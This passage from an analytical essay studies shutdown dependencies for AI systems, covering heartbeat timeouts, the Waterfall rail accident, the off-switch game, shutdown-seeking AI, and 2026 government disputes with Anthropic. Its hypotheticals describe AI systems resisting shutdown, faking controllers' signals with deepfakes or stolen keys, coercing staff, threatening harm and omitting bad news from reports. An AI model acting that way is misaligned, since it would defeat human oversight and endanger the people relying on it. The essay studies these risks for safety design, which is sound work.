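Governments could combine the two by letting licences renew automatically unless a majority objected, but AI would again keep running if they deadlocked. A treaty would have to choose whether AI runs or stops in that case, and neither default is neutral.

### How long to wait

A little algebra shows the drawbacks and benefits of a longer timeout in a dependency that uses heartbeats. Suppose the controllers send a heartbeat every T minutes, the network loses each one with probability p, and the system stops after m misses in a row.

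If the controllers disappear just after sending a heartbeat, the first miss comes T minutes later and the system stops at the mth miss, after mT minutes. If they disappear just before the next heartbeat is due, it stops after about (m − 1)T minutes. The system therefore runs unsupervised for at most mT minutes, and for (m − ½)T minutes on average.

While the controllers are still there, a false stop happens only if the network loses m heartbeats in a row. If the network loses each heartbeat independently with probability p, the chance of a false stop at any given heartbeat is about p^m. A system that receives a heartbeat every ten minutes should get 52,560 a year. If the network loses 1% of them, stopping at the first miss causes about 526 false stops a year. Waiting for two misses in a row reduces this to about five a year, and waiting for three reduces it to about one every 19 years.

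Allowing one more missed heartbeat before the system stops makes false stops about a hundred times rarer, but it also lets the system run unsupervised for ten more minutes. Sending heartbeats more often seems better still, because it doesn't lengthen that time. With a 30-minute timeout, there would be 175 false stops a year if heartbeats were sent every half-hour, but practically none if they were sent every minute, since the network would have to lose thirty in a row.

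### When one fault silences everything

Message losses on real networks aren't independent, because one fault can block every message for hours. OpenAI reports that on 11 December 2024 a change meant to improve reliability left all its services degraded or unavailable from 3:16 to 7:38 p.m. Pacific time. If the fault had blocked a heartbeat sent every ten minutes throughout that period, 26 in a row would have been lost. If each heartbeat had an independent 1% chance of being lost, the chance of losing 26 in a row would be one in 10^52.

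Suppose the network also has four outages a year, and each outage has a 50% chance of lasting at least 40 more minutes, however long it has already lasted. These numbers are invented, but they change the result substantially.

| Misses before stopping | Longest unsupervised running | False stops, independent losses only | False stops, with outages as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 minutes | 526 a year | 529 a year |
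| 2 | 20 minutes | 5 a year | 8 a year |
| 3 | 30 minutes | 1 in 19 years | 3 a year |
| 12 | 2 hours | Practically none | 1 in 2 years |
| 24 | 4 hours | Practically none | 1 in 15 years |

To keep false stops below one in ten years, the controllers now have to let the system run unsupervised for nearly four hours instead of half an hour. Sending heartbeats more often no longer helps much, because an hour-long outage blocks them all, whether they are sent every minute or every ten minutes.

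The longer timeout is worthwhile if the false stops it prevents would cost more than the extra damage it allows. Suppose the system really loses its controllers once in a hundred years and then does £10 million of damage an hour until it stops. Each year, waiting two hours instead of half an hour adds an average of £150,000 of damage and prevents about two false stops. The longer wait is then worthwhile if a false stop costs more than about £70,000, which is plausible for a large company but not for a program that drafts letters.

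That calculation assumes the damage grows steadily. If a system could do something irreversible within twenty minutes of losing contact with its controllers, such as copying itself to computers elsewhere, a half-hour timeout would not prevent it. A company that could not tolerate a shorter timeout would need another safeguard.

Sending the heartbeat over a second route can reduce false stops without lengthening the timeout. If each route loses 1% of messages independently, both lose the same heartbeat only once in 10,000. A system that stops at the first missed heartbeat would then have five false stops a year instead of 526, not counting outages. But if one loss in ten comes from a fault that affects both routes, it would have 57.

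Two routes for a heartbeat can share a dependency that is easy to overlook. OpenAI's *Elevated Errors on API and ChatGPT* describes an outage on 21 November that lasted more than three and a half hours and at its worst made 75% of ChatGPT requests fail. Database maintenance had made both read replicas, the copies that answer queries, unavailable at the same time. The service that relied on them checks the identity of users, and of OpenAI's own systems when they contact one another. If a heartbeat had needed that service to prove where it came from, sending it over a second cable would not have helped.

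Shared faults also make systems stop at the same time. If a thousand hospitals each ran a system that stopped after three independent misses, there would be about 53 false stops a year, spread over the year, and clerks could probably handle each one by telephone. But if all the hospitals relied on the same network, one long outage would stop all thousand systems at once, and every clerk would be calling the same suppliers.

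An outage is also more likely when something has happened to the controllers, since a fire or an attack on their building might cut the cables too. The system can't distinguish a network fault from the loss of its controllers by silence alone, so it has to stop in both cases. With the outages in the table and a three-miss rule, if the controllers disappeared once in a hundred years, that would account for about one stop in 265. Staff who had seen only network faults would be tempted to restart the system without finding out why the signal had stopped.

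## Does a signal from a human show that humans are in control?

A missing heartbeat signal may mean only that a cable has failed. A signal that arrives on time can also mislead, because the machine detects only pressure, movement or a string of digits. Its designers have to decide whether that input shows that a body is present, that someone is alive, that the person is attentive, or that the person freely consents to what the machine is doing.

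| What the signal is taken to show | A device that tests for it | Who could pass without being in control |
|---|---|---|
| A body is present | A seat switch that stops a tractor when the driver gets off | A dead driver |
| Someone is alive | A wristband that measures a pulse | A sleeping operator |
| The person is attentive | A lamp that the operator must put out within ten seconds | A hostage |
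| The person freely consents | A private conversation with a colleague who knows the person well | Someone acting on false information |

Each claim in the table includes the ones above it, since nobody can consent without paying attention, or pay attention without being alive. But evidence for one claim doesn't establish the claims below it. A pulse, for example, doesn't show whether a person is awake. An AI system's heartbeat signal is supposed to show that the controller still consents, which is much harder to detect than a body on a seat, and even a device that only has to detect an unconscious driver can fail.

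### The Waterfall accident

On 31 January 2003, a train left Waterfall station, south of Sydney, carrying 47 passengers, a driver and a guard. The New South Wales Ministry of Transport's investigation report, *Waterfall*, concluded that the driver very probably became incapacitated soon afterwards with the controls at full power. About 70 seconds after he applied full power, the train entered a 60 km/h curve at about 117 km/h and overturned, killing him and six passengers. A separate Special Commission of Inquiry found that he had suffered a sudden cardiac arrest, according to NSW State Archives' *Special Commission of Inquiry into the Waterfall Rail Accident*.

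The train had a dead man's switch. To keep the train running, the driver had to either twist a handle or hold a pedal in a middle position with his feet. Pressing the pedal too hard or too lightly cut the power and applied the emergency brakes, so the train should have stopped whether a driver slumped onto the pedal or his feet slipped off it. But this driver weighed about 118 kg, and after he collapsed, the weight of his legs probably kept the pedal in the middle position.

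Investigators measured the pedals on this train and five others. Setting a pedal took a force equal to the weight of about 9 kg, but keeping it set took only about half that. The investigators also asked three police officers with the driver's height and build to pretend to be unconscious in a simulator. The weight of both legs held the pedal in place, and a single foot could hold it when the legs were crossed.

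When investigators tested the crashed train's pedal, it detected a force between two limits, as designed. A force in that range was good evidence that someone was in the seat, but the railway had been relying on it as evidence that the driver was conscious.

The State Rail Authority, which ran the trains, had known about the problem for more than 14 years. One of its instructors reported in November 1988, the year the trains entered service, that the weight of his legs would hold the pedal. The manufacturer replied in 1990 that it could not reproduce the fault, and in 1991 accepted that it was theoretically possible for a driver heavier than 115 kg. Nobody had fixed it by 2003. Routine checks did not detect the fault, because the engineer who inspected the pedal every 90 days only pressed it and watched for a light to come on. This confirmed that a conscious person could set the pedal, but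 did not test whether the train would stop if the driver lost consciousness.

Some drivers had also deliberately defeated the device by wedging a signal flag's handle between the desk and the pedal. Investigators found matching wear marks in all 29 cars they sampled at random, though maintenance staff may have made some of the marks. Drivers had complained that the controls were causing something like repetitive strain injury, which may be why some looked for an alternative. With a flag handle in place, the signal did not even show that a body was present. There was no evidence that the driver who died had ever wedged the pedal.

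The second safeguard was the guard at the other end of the train, who could have applied the emergency brakes. But the railway had not trained guards to recognise a speeding train, some guards were reluctant to challenge drivers, and this one was probably very tired. He realised something was wrong only when the train did not brake at the usual place.

The ministry's investigators wanted the railway to fix the pedals urgently and to make sure that nothing in the cab could hold one down. They also considered vigilance controls, which, like the American locomotive alerter, brake the train if the driver does nothing for too long. One type, already in use on other trains in the state, could have prevented this accident. But they warned that a train could get out of control before even the quickest vigilance control reacted. A train is safer with both devices, because the pedal gives continuous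 but weak evidence about the driver, and a vigilance control adds stronger evidence at intervals.

The Special Commission reached a similar conclusion in its final report. ONRSR's *Status of Waterfall rail accident recommendations* (2018), from Australia's national rail safety regulator, lists its recommendation that every train have at least two independent engineering defences against an incapacitated driver. The commission also called for automatic train protection, which slows a train that is going too fast whatever the driver does. By March 2020 the regulator had closed all but two of the commission's 177 recommendations, but automatic train protection was still open. ONRSR's *Waterfall SCOI Implementation Report 40* (2020) gives September 2022 as the expected date for full deployment, nearly twenty years after the accident.

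Automatic train protection would have worked at Waterfall because it does not depend on evidence about the driver. An AI system could have similar limits that apply no matter how regular the heartbeat is. For example, a hospital's supply system might be unable to order more than twice the previous week's amount of morphine without a pharmacist's approval.

### Would an AI that needs people protect them?

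A shutdown dependency might seem to give an AI system a selfish reason to look after people. If the system stops when its controllers die, it has to keep them alive to keep running.

This argument assumes that the system values running, that it cannot get the signal in any other way, and that it needs free people rather than merely living or captive ones. In each of the following cases, one of these premises fails while the other two hold.

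A chemical company tells its AI system to maximize profits for the year ending 31 December. The system calculates that it can raise them by cancelling maintenance at the plant where its controllers work. This will probably cause an explosion in January, which would kill the controllers and stop the system. But the system places no value on running after the accounts close.

Suppose a controller at a power company authorises the company's AI system by video every morning, and the system is trying to keep itself running. The check is meant to confirm that the controller is there of her own free will. After a year, the system has enough recordings of her to produce a fake that passes the check, so it can keep running without her.

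For example, an AI system might run the heating, doors and food stores at an isolated research station. It can't fake its heartbeat, because a member of staff must solve a new puzzle every hour. If the staff discussed switching it off, it could lock the doors and release food only in return for solved puzzles. The staff would still be alive and attentive, and the heartbeat would continue without interruption.

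The premise that the system values running is more plausible than the first case may suggest, because almost any goal gives a system some reason to keep running until it has finished. Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's remark that "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". But a system whose only goal is to fetch the coffee has no reason to protect anybody after delivering it.

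The premise about the signal depends on engineering. Digital signatures are much harder to fake than a video call, but a signature proves only that somebody used the right key. OpenAI's agents found working credentials for Hugging Face during the break-in of July 2026, so a system might well steal a key. It could then use the key to fake the signal, as the flag handles did in the Sydney trains.

The hardest part is making sure that the system needs people who are free to withhold the signal. A system that values running very highly would have a strong reason to protect its controllers from fires and heart attacks, but also to stop them from withholding the signal. Similarly, a dairy farmer protects his cows from wolves because he needs them alive, but he also keeps them behind a fence. Conitzer notes that there is already some experimental support for the idea that advanced AI systems may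 resist being shut down.

A system might get the signal without locking anyone up. If the controllers see only the reports it writes for them, it could win their consent by leaving out bad news. They could still withhold the signal, but they would not know of any reason to.

Even if all three premises held, the argument would apply only to the people whose signal the system needs. If the signal comes from three engineers in one building, the system has a reason to keep them safe but no comparable reason to protect everyone else. Requiring signals from more people would give it a reason to protect more people, but no practical scheme would require a signal from everyone.

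### The off-switch game

An AI system might instead accept being switched off because it thinks the person at the switch may know better. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) presents a simple mathematical model of this idea. A machine's goal is to do what is best for a person, but it isn't sure what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or tell the person its plan and wait. The person can then let it go ahead or switch it off.

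Suppose a household robot is deciding whether to throw out a pile of old papers. It thinks there is a 60% chance that they are rubbish, in which case throwing them out is worth 10 to their owner, and a 40% chance that the owner needs them, in which case it is worth −10. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0.

If the robot asks an owner who always makes the right choice, the papers are discarded only when they are rubbish, so asking is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. The robot gains 4 by letting the owner decide, which is the average harm that asking avoids (0.4 × 10).

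Now suppose the owner is sometimes distracted and makes the right choice with probability r, whether or not the papers matter. Asking is then worth 0.6 × r × 10 − 0.4 × (1 − r) × 10, which simplifies to 10r − 4.

| How often the owner is right | Value of acting at once | Value of asking | Gain from asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 90% | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| 80% | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 60% | 2 | 2 | 0 |
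| 50% | 2 | 1 | −1 |

The gain disappears when the owner is right 60% of the time, because the robot would be right just as often without asking. The more confident the robot is, the more reliable the owner must be for asking to help. If the robot were 95% sure that the papers were rubbish, acting without asking would be worth 9, while asking an owner who is right 90% of the time would be worth 8.5.

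The robot has more reason to ask when a mistake would do more harm. Suppose it is still 95% sure, but in the remaining 5% of cases the pile contains the only copy of a will, and losing that is worth −1,000. Acting is now worth −40.5 on average, while asking the same owner is worth about 3.6.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that when a person always chooses correctly, asking that person is never worse for the machine than the alternatives, and is strictly better if the machine thinks its plan might be either good or bad. They also show that a machine that is certain of what the person wants will defer only to someone who never makes a mistake. Their example of an unreliable person is a toddler riding alone to preschool in a self-driving car, who should not have an off switch.

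The result depends on the person's choice being evidence about whether the plan is good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues contrast a person at the switch with a bolt of lightning, which would turn the machine off whether its plan was good or bad. A timeout is more like the lightning. In the earlier example with network outages, only about one stop in 265 happened because the controllers had disappeared, and even that stop would not be evidence about whether the robot should keep the papers. A machine that reasoned as in the game would accept its owner's decision to stop it but would expect no benefit from obeying a timeout, so a shutdown dependency has to work without the machine's agreement.

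The person also has to be choosing freely. If a burglar holds a gun to the owner's head, the owner's answer reflects what the burglar wants. An owner who answers promptly would pass any test of attentiveness, but a robot that deferred to that answer would be obeying the burglar.

The off-switch game produced a precise result that later papers examined, including *Should Robots Be Obedient?* (2017) and *Off-switching not guaranteed* (2025). Conitzer, who cites both, points out that deferring to people makes an AI safe only if those people can judge when to shut it down and then do so. People may find a very capable system hard to assess, or may not want to give up what it does for them.

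The game also assumes that the machine's goal is to serve the person. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) considers agents more generally and looks for an agent that pursues its goals competently, shuts down when someone presses a button, and doesn't try to influence whether anyone presses it. He proves three theorems suggesting that agents that meet some innocent-looking conditions will often try to prevent or cause the button press, even when this disadvantages them.

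Small changes can upset an agent's indifference to shutdown. Suppose an agent has no preference between stopping today and running for another year. Under the theorems' conditions, the agent will prefer running if the extra year becomes slightly better, and so may resist shutdown, but will prefer stopping if the year becomes slightly worse, and so may try to get itself switched off.

### An AI that wants to be switched off

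*Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein and Robinson, 2024) proposes giving an AI system only one final goal, to be shut down, and making that goal hard to reach. For example, developers could lock the system's off button in a digital safe and offer to open the safe once the system has done enough useful work. If the system learned to hack, it could open the safe itself, but it would then press the button and shut down. The goal would act as a tripwire that stopped the system when it became dangerously capable.

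They see two other advantages. Shutdown is easier to define than human flourishing, and developers could train a system to seek it by rewarding the system for pressing a button. Shutdown is also a goal that a system can finish, because a system that has shut down can't do anything more. A system that has to make a thousand paperclips can never be completely certain that it has succeeded, so it might keep recounting them and making spares, using up more and more resources.

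Training could still mistakenly teach the system to value pressing the button rather than shutting down. The system might then disconnect the button so that it could keep pressing it without shutting down.

Conitzer develops the proposal by placing one sandbox, a sealed computing environment, inside another. The inner one is deliberately weak, the outer one is as strong as possible, and the off button is between them. Any ability that would worry the developers should also provide a quick way out of the inner sandbox. If they fear the system might get onto the open internet, they can set up a website that shuts it down as soon as it visits. The system's secondary goal is to be helpful if it can't shut down.

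The obvious objection is that a system that wants to be off might threaten people until they switch it off. Suppose such a system controls a hospital's oxygen supply and announces that it will send the next delivery to the wrong city unless somebody shuts it down by noon. The staff would have good reason to believe it, because misdirecting the oxygen would make them more likely to shut it down, so the system would want to do it anyway. In Schelling's terms, this makes the announcement a warning rather than a threat. The system can also credibly assure the staff that it won't misdirect the oxygen if they comply, because it can't misdirect anything once it is off. Giving in would keep this delivery on course but leave the hospital without its supply system.

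Goldstein and Robinson reply that this would be a safe way to fail. In their example, developers ask a system for cute pictures of animals, and it produces disturbing ones so that they will turn it off. The developers turn it off and change the next version so that this behaviour earns a lower reward than cooperating. This reply works for disturbing pictures, but in the hospital example, patients might die during the first attempt, before the developers could change the system.

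Developers could also refuse to reward a threat with a quick shutdown. Goldstein and Robinson suggest a "slow shutdown", which reduces the system's computing power until it is almost off and can no longer manipulate anyone. If a day's useful work ended in a full shutdown and a threat led to a month of being almost off, the system would do better by working. This deters the system only if the staff can cut its computing power before it does much harm and the system expects them to do so.

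A system might go further and try to overpower people before pressing the button, so that nobody could interfere. Goldstein and Robinson think this would usually be a mistake for the system, because people might defeat the attempt, whereas pressing the button would probably work. Anyone who noticed the attempt could also let the system shut down. They acknowledge a worse possibility, in which the system regards all its copies as part of itself and tries to destroy the world to make sure they have all stopped.

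Conitzer relies more on the order in which abilities appear. In the inner sandbox, developers could put puzzles about human psychology that are easier than manipulating a real person, and let the system out as soon as it solved them. A system clever enough to frighten the hospital's staff would already have had an easier way to stop.

For this to guarantee safety, four things have to be true:

- every dangerous ability has a weaker form that is enough to reach the button
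- developers test a system with the weaker form before they build one with the dangerous form
- that system presses the button immediately
- the developers then stop building stronger systems

Conitzer calls these assumptions "rather strong" and sets them out to show how hard it is to make the scheme foolproof. Even if each had an independent 90% chance of holding, the chance that all four hold would be only about 66%. The last may be the least likely to hold, because a company whose product keeps switching itself off will be tempted to make the button harder to reach and try again.

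The proposal could also cause a new kind of false stop. Conitzer imagines a system that works for years, while people come to depend on it, perhaps for their survival, and then finds a way to its button and stops. People could go back to an older version, but if the newer one had escaped by using a newly published discovery, the older one might use it too. Conitzer therefore prefers puzzles that a system either solves at once or never solves.

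Goldstein and Robinson also suggest that developers could use shutdown-seeking systems only to test their methods of building AI, and give the systems they release other goals. Users would then not face threats from a shutdown-seeking system, but the released systems would lack the tripwire.

Combining a shutdown-seeking AI with a shutdown dependency would be dangerous. An AI whose goal was to shut down could achieve it by cutting the cable that carried its controllers' signal or by killing them. This would reverse the argument that an AI will protect the people it needs, because their survival would keep it running. Developers who wanted both safeguards would have to make sure the system always had an easier way to stop than blocking the signal or harming its controllers.

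## When can the power to stop an AI be used to coerce?

A controller who can stop an AI system can coerce people only if they would rather give in than risk the stop. Let V be the loss a stop would cause them, d the loss from giving in to the demand, and q the probability they assign to a stop if they refuse. Their expected loss from refusing is qV, so they give in if qV is greater than d. The operator of a lawn mower has no leverage because V is close to zero. A company that supplies software to a bank may also have none if the bank is sure the company would never dare to stop the software.

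As with an automatic deterrent, the force of the threat depends on how much giving in lowers the chance that the system stops. If the system has a chance e of stopping even when the target gives in, q − e replaces q.

### Threatening to do nothing

Suppose a hospital would lose £5 million if the AI system that orders its supplies stopped. The company that runs the system demands an extra £400,000. The hospital should pay if it thinks the company is more than 8% likely to stop the system when refused.

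If the company has a kill switch, a manager must order the shutdown, knowing that patients may die, and an engineer must carry it out. Either of them might back out, and a judge might forbid it. The hospital puts q, the chance that the company carries out its threat, at 5%. Refusing the company's demand would then cost the hospital £250,000 on average, and it refuses.

Now suppose the system needs a new authorisation from the company every month. The company can carry out its threat by not signing the renewal. Nobody has to give a shocking order, and the company can blame the delay on paperwork. If its managers can't agree on what to do, the system still stops. The hospital has to act before the month ends, by paying, finding a replacement or persuading a judge to make the company renew. Judges are generally more willing to forbid an act than to order one. The hospital now puts q at 30%,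 so it pays, because refusing would cost £1.5 million on average.

To carry out a threat against the hospital, a company with a kill switch has to act, like the moving car in Schelling's example, while a company with an expiring authorisation only has to withhold renewal, like the car already parked across the road. Unlike the owner of a deterrent that nobody can call off, the second company can still change its mind and renew at the last minute. If it didn't renew, it would lose the hospital's fees and probably face a lawsuit. For these reasons, q is 30% rather than close to 100%.

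Monthly renewal has a drawback for an extortionist, because the company could repeat its demand next month and has no easy way to promise that it won't. A hospital that expected to pay £400,000 a month for a year would expect to pay £4.8 million in total. If refusing once would end the demands, the hospital would do better to refuse and accept the 30% risk.

### Who threatens whom

The hospital's supplier is only one of the people who could gain from its dependence.

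| Situation | Who gains leverage | Whose loss counts as V | What they might want |
|---|---|---|---|
| A controller threatens users | The controller | The users' | Money or obedience |
| An outsider threatens or captures the controller | A criminal or a government | The controller's or the users' | Control of the system, or a change in the controller's conduct |
| A controller is too important to lose | The controller | The public's | Safety from attack or arrest |
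| An operator resists a justified stop | The operator | The public's | To keep the system running |

A gang that kidnapped the engineer who signs the renewals could make the same demand of the hospital. A government could instead threaten the company. The company's own losses would then matter most, because it might give in to protect its sales even if every hospital could manage without its AI.

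A controller can also gain protection without threatening anyone. Suppose a company's founder has to renew the authorisation for a city's water system with his fingerprint every morning. The police have evidence that he defrauded his investors, but arresting him would stop the pumps, so they wait until engineers have built a substitute. Like the man holding down a bomb's switch, he is safe because removing him would cause harm. No such person was central to the AI disputes of 2026, but a badly designed shutdown dependency could put someone in that position.

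An operator that resists a stop may be telling the truth about the harm a stop would cause. If a regulator finds that a supply system has been hiding orders from auditors, the operator can reply that forty hospitals will run out of oxygen if the system is shut down. In Schelling's terms this is a warning rather than a threat, but it deters the regulator just as a threat would, and the operator may have neglected to prepare a backup because the lack of one protects its business.

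### How a stop becomes more costly

The essay *Can't we just unplug it?* describes six properties that make a system hard to turn off. The system may gain power quickly, hide its harmful goals, have no single point of failure, defend itself, copy itself and spread, or become something people depend on. The first five mostly make a stop harder to carry out or less likely to come in time. Dependence makes a successful stop more harmful, so it is the property that raises V.

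The essay gives two reasons why dependence protects a system from being shut down. A shutdown does more damage when other valuable things depend on the system, and the people who value those things have a reason to oppose it. When officials ask whether "we" can unplug an AI, the answer depends partly on whether the people who would lose something agree. The essay predicts that some of the earliest resistance will come from people who see an AI as a friend or partner.

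The hospital can become more dependent on the system without deciding to. In the first year it still employs clerks who know the suppliers, and a stop would cost £500,000. With q at 30%, the most the company could extract is £150,000. By the fifth year the clerks have retired, nobody has updated the telephone list, and the suppliers accept orders only in the system's format. V has risen to £5 million, and the company can extract ten times as much without having changed its authorisations.

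The rising cost of a stop also weakens the case of a regulator who has good reason to order one. If leaving the system running for another month carries an expected harm of £1 million, stopping it is worthwhile in the first year, when a stop costs less than that, but not in the fifth, when it costs more. When users let their backups decay, they therefore make it harder for anyone to order a justified stop, as well as making it easier for the controller to threaten one.

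### When a regulator makes the threat

Under Schelling's definition, even a speeding fine is coercion. Most people object only when an official uses a power for something other than its purpose. A food inspector who finds rats in a restaurant is regulating it if he closes it until the owner gets rid of them, but he is extorting a favour if he closes it until the owner hires the inspector's nephew.

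Two tests help distinguish regulation from this narrower, objectionable kind of coercion. The first is whether the stop, or the change that would end it, reduces the danger the official cites. The second is whether the official would treat anyone else with the same kitchen the same way.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The American AI company Anthropic has been accused of being able to make such a threat and has been the target of one. The US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, began using Anthropic's Claude models in military operations in 2024, according to a court order in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Anthropic's contract terms prohibited using the models for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

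Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) draws on a later court opinion to describe what happened next. In January 2026 the secretary, Pete Hegseth, told the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept such language. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

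The government did much more than end a contract with Anthropic. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), President Trump and Hegseth labelled the company a supply-chain risk and ordered every federal agency to permanently stop using its products. They also banned defence contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military.

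The Pentagon's explanation was that Anthropic could threaten its user. In a filing quoted in Engadget's *Defense Department says Anthropic poses 'unacceptable risk' to national security*, the department warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war if the company felt that someone had crossed its "red lines". Anthropic replied that it had no kill switch and could not see how the Pentagon used a model after deployment, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). At a hearing that S&P Global reported, the government's lawyer did not dispute this but argued that Anthropic might tamper with future updates. The judge, Rita Lin, wondered why questioning the Pentagon's terms should lead to suspicion "that they might build in a kill switch".

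If Anthropic was right about the technology, q was close to zero for any copy of Claude that the Pentagon was already running. The company would have some leverage over updates, because a military that wants each new version needs the company's cooperation, which it could withhold by doing nothing. But this leverage is weak, since the old version keeps working.

The government's better argument did not depend on a kill switch. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that the government's lawyer told the appeals court in May that the main issue was trust, and that Anthropic might well add new red lines. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that a company is free to decline the Pentagon's business, but that the military faces uncertainty if a vital supplier reserves control over lawful uses. The timetable for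 removing Claude gives this argument some support, because the Pentagon's chief information officer allowed up to 180 days, and a department that may need six months to replace a system has good reason to worry about losing it suddenly.

The courts have disagreed, partly because the government acted under two different laws. In late August, Judge Lin set aside the designation made under one law, calling the government's record "slim". ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that on 25 September two of three appeals judges upheld the designation made under the other. According to Bot Mutiny, the majority found "ample support" for the view that Claude was a security risk in the Pentagon's systems.

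Anthropic asked the appeals court to reconsider, arguing that the decision exposes companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words suggest that it had other threats in mind. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted on 20 November that the full court would probably rehear the case.

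Buyers routinely drop suppliers whose terms don't suit them, but banning contractors from unrelated business with Anthropic is much harder to defend, because it does nothing to protect the Pentagon's systems from Claude. The ban and the three-day deadline together make the episode look like an outsider coercing a controller. Anthropic refused, so it must have thought that giving up its two limits would hurt it more than refusing was likely to.

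### The order of 12 June

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Mythos 5 went to a small number of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. Fable 5, the same model with stronger safeguards, went on general release.

Two days later Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told officials that its researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting the model that bypasses its safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reconstructs what happened on 12 June. At 1 p.m., according to a source at Anthropic, the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. The models stayed up, and that evening Anthropic received a letter placing them under export controls.

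The order barred access by any foreign national, anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic cut everyone off because it could not reliably tell which users were foreign. Users had lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m.

The 90-minute demand gave the government little leverage. If Anthropic gave in, it would lose the models, and if it refused, the worst likely result was that the government would force it to withdraw them. Because d was nearly as large as V, qV could hardly be greater than d.

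The government's position was much stronger once the order was in force. Anthropic now needed the Commerce Department to grant a licence or change its mind. The department could keep the models off the market by doing nothing, while Anthropic lost sales every day. A controller is in the same position once the authorisation it grants has lapsed.

On 26 June the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company had trained a new filter, which blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless coding requests. Anthropic also promised government testers earlier access to new models, along with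 staff and computing power for joint research. Some of this continued work Anthropic was already doing, so the order extracted less than this list suggests.

The two sides gave incompatible accounts of why the order was issued. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, wrote that Amodei had refused either to fix the jailbreak or to withdraw the model, and that the administration had acted reluctantly. Fortune (2026) reports that he also denied any link to the Pentagon dispute. An official quoted in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* blamed the company for responding carelessly, while a source close to Anthropic said the company had received no details at first and had never refused to fix anything.

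Anthropic mainly argued that the jailbreak was trivial. It tested eight other models, including some of its own older and weaker ones, and all of them could reproduce the only attack demonstrated in Amazon's report. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but Katie Moussouris, a security expert it shared the report with, also told Axios that the government's response was out of proportion.

A jailbreak does not explain well why the order banned only foreigners, since an American criminal could use it just as easily. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* suggests a better explanation, which is concern that a Chinese organisation had gained access to Mythos. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, referred to an evaluation of "diversion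 risks" when he withdrew the controls. In export law, diversion means that goods reach people who are not supposed to have them.

The legal basis was also questionable. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calls it plausible on its face, but notes that nobody had used export controls to restrict access to an AI model before. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* is more doubtful, because users receive the model's answers but not the model itself, and regulators had treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The letter also cited a rule about military intelligence in certain countries, such as Russia and China, although the order covered citizens of every foreign country.

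The order passes the inspector's first test fairly well. Withdrawing the models reduced the danger officials described, and the controls ended after Anthropic fixed the jailbreak. Anthropic's published commitments did not include dropping its limits on surveillance or autonomous weapons. One would expect that concession if the government had been using the order to win the Pentagon's argument.

The order does worse on equal treatment. It applied to one company, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities. An official told Axios that no other model had reached the level of Mythos, but that would not explain a ban based on a jailbreak that gave users nothing special. Hegseth's public celebration also made the order look more like punishment. On balance it looks more like hasty regulation, but the case for regulation depends heavily on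 evidence about Chinese access that the government has not published.

Whatever its motive, the order raised everyone's estimate of q. "Companies will not screw with the White House," one person told Axios, calling the result a de facto licensing regime. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, describes the administration's later framework for reviewing new models as voluntary in name only. Bove points out that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and that the risk of another shutdown could interfere with the sale. If that risk lowered the company's $965 billion valuation by even 1%, the company would lose nearly $10 billion in value without anyone making a new threat.

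Users lost less than Anthropic did, because its other models kept working. But Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that the people cut off included cyber defenders in allied countries. The government also faced some pressure. Rozenshtein thought it wanted a quick settlement because a long ban could shake confidence in the whole American AI industry. That pressure would have been far greater if hospitals and power stations had relied on the model for five years.

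### The AI Kill Switch Act

On 23 July 2026 Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would give the government an explicit power to order a shutdown. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that AI safety groups praised the bill. The bill would cover systems developed with more than $100 million of computing power, if the company and its affiliates earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year.

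The text of the bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), has four triggers:

- something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- the system does something unintended that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million of damage
- the system hides an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario

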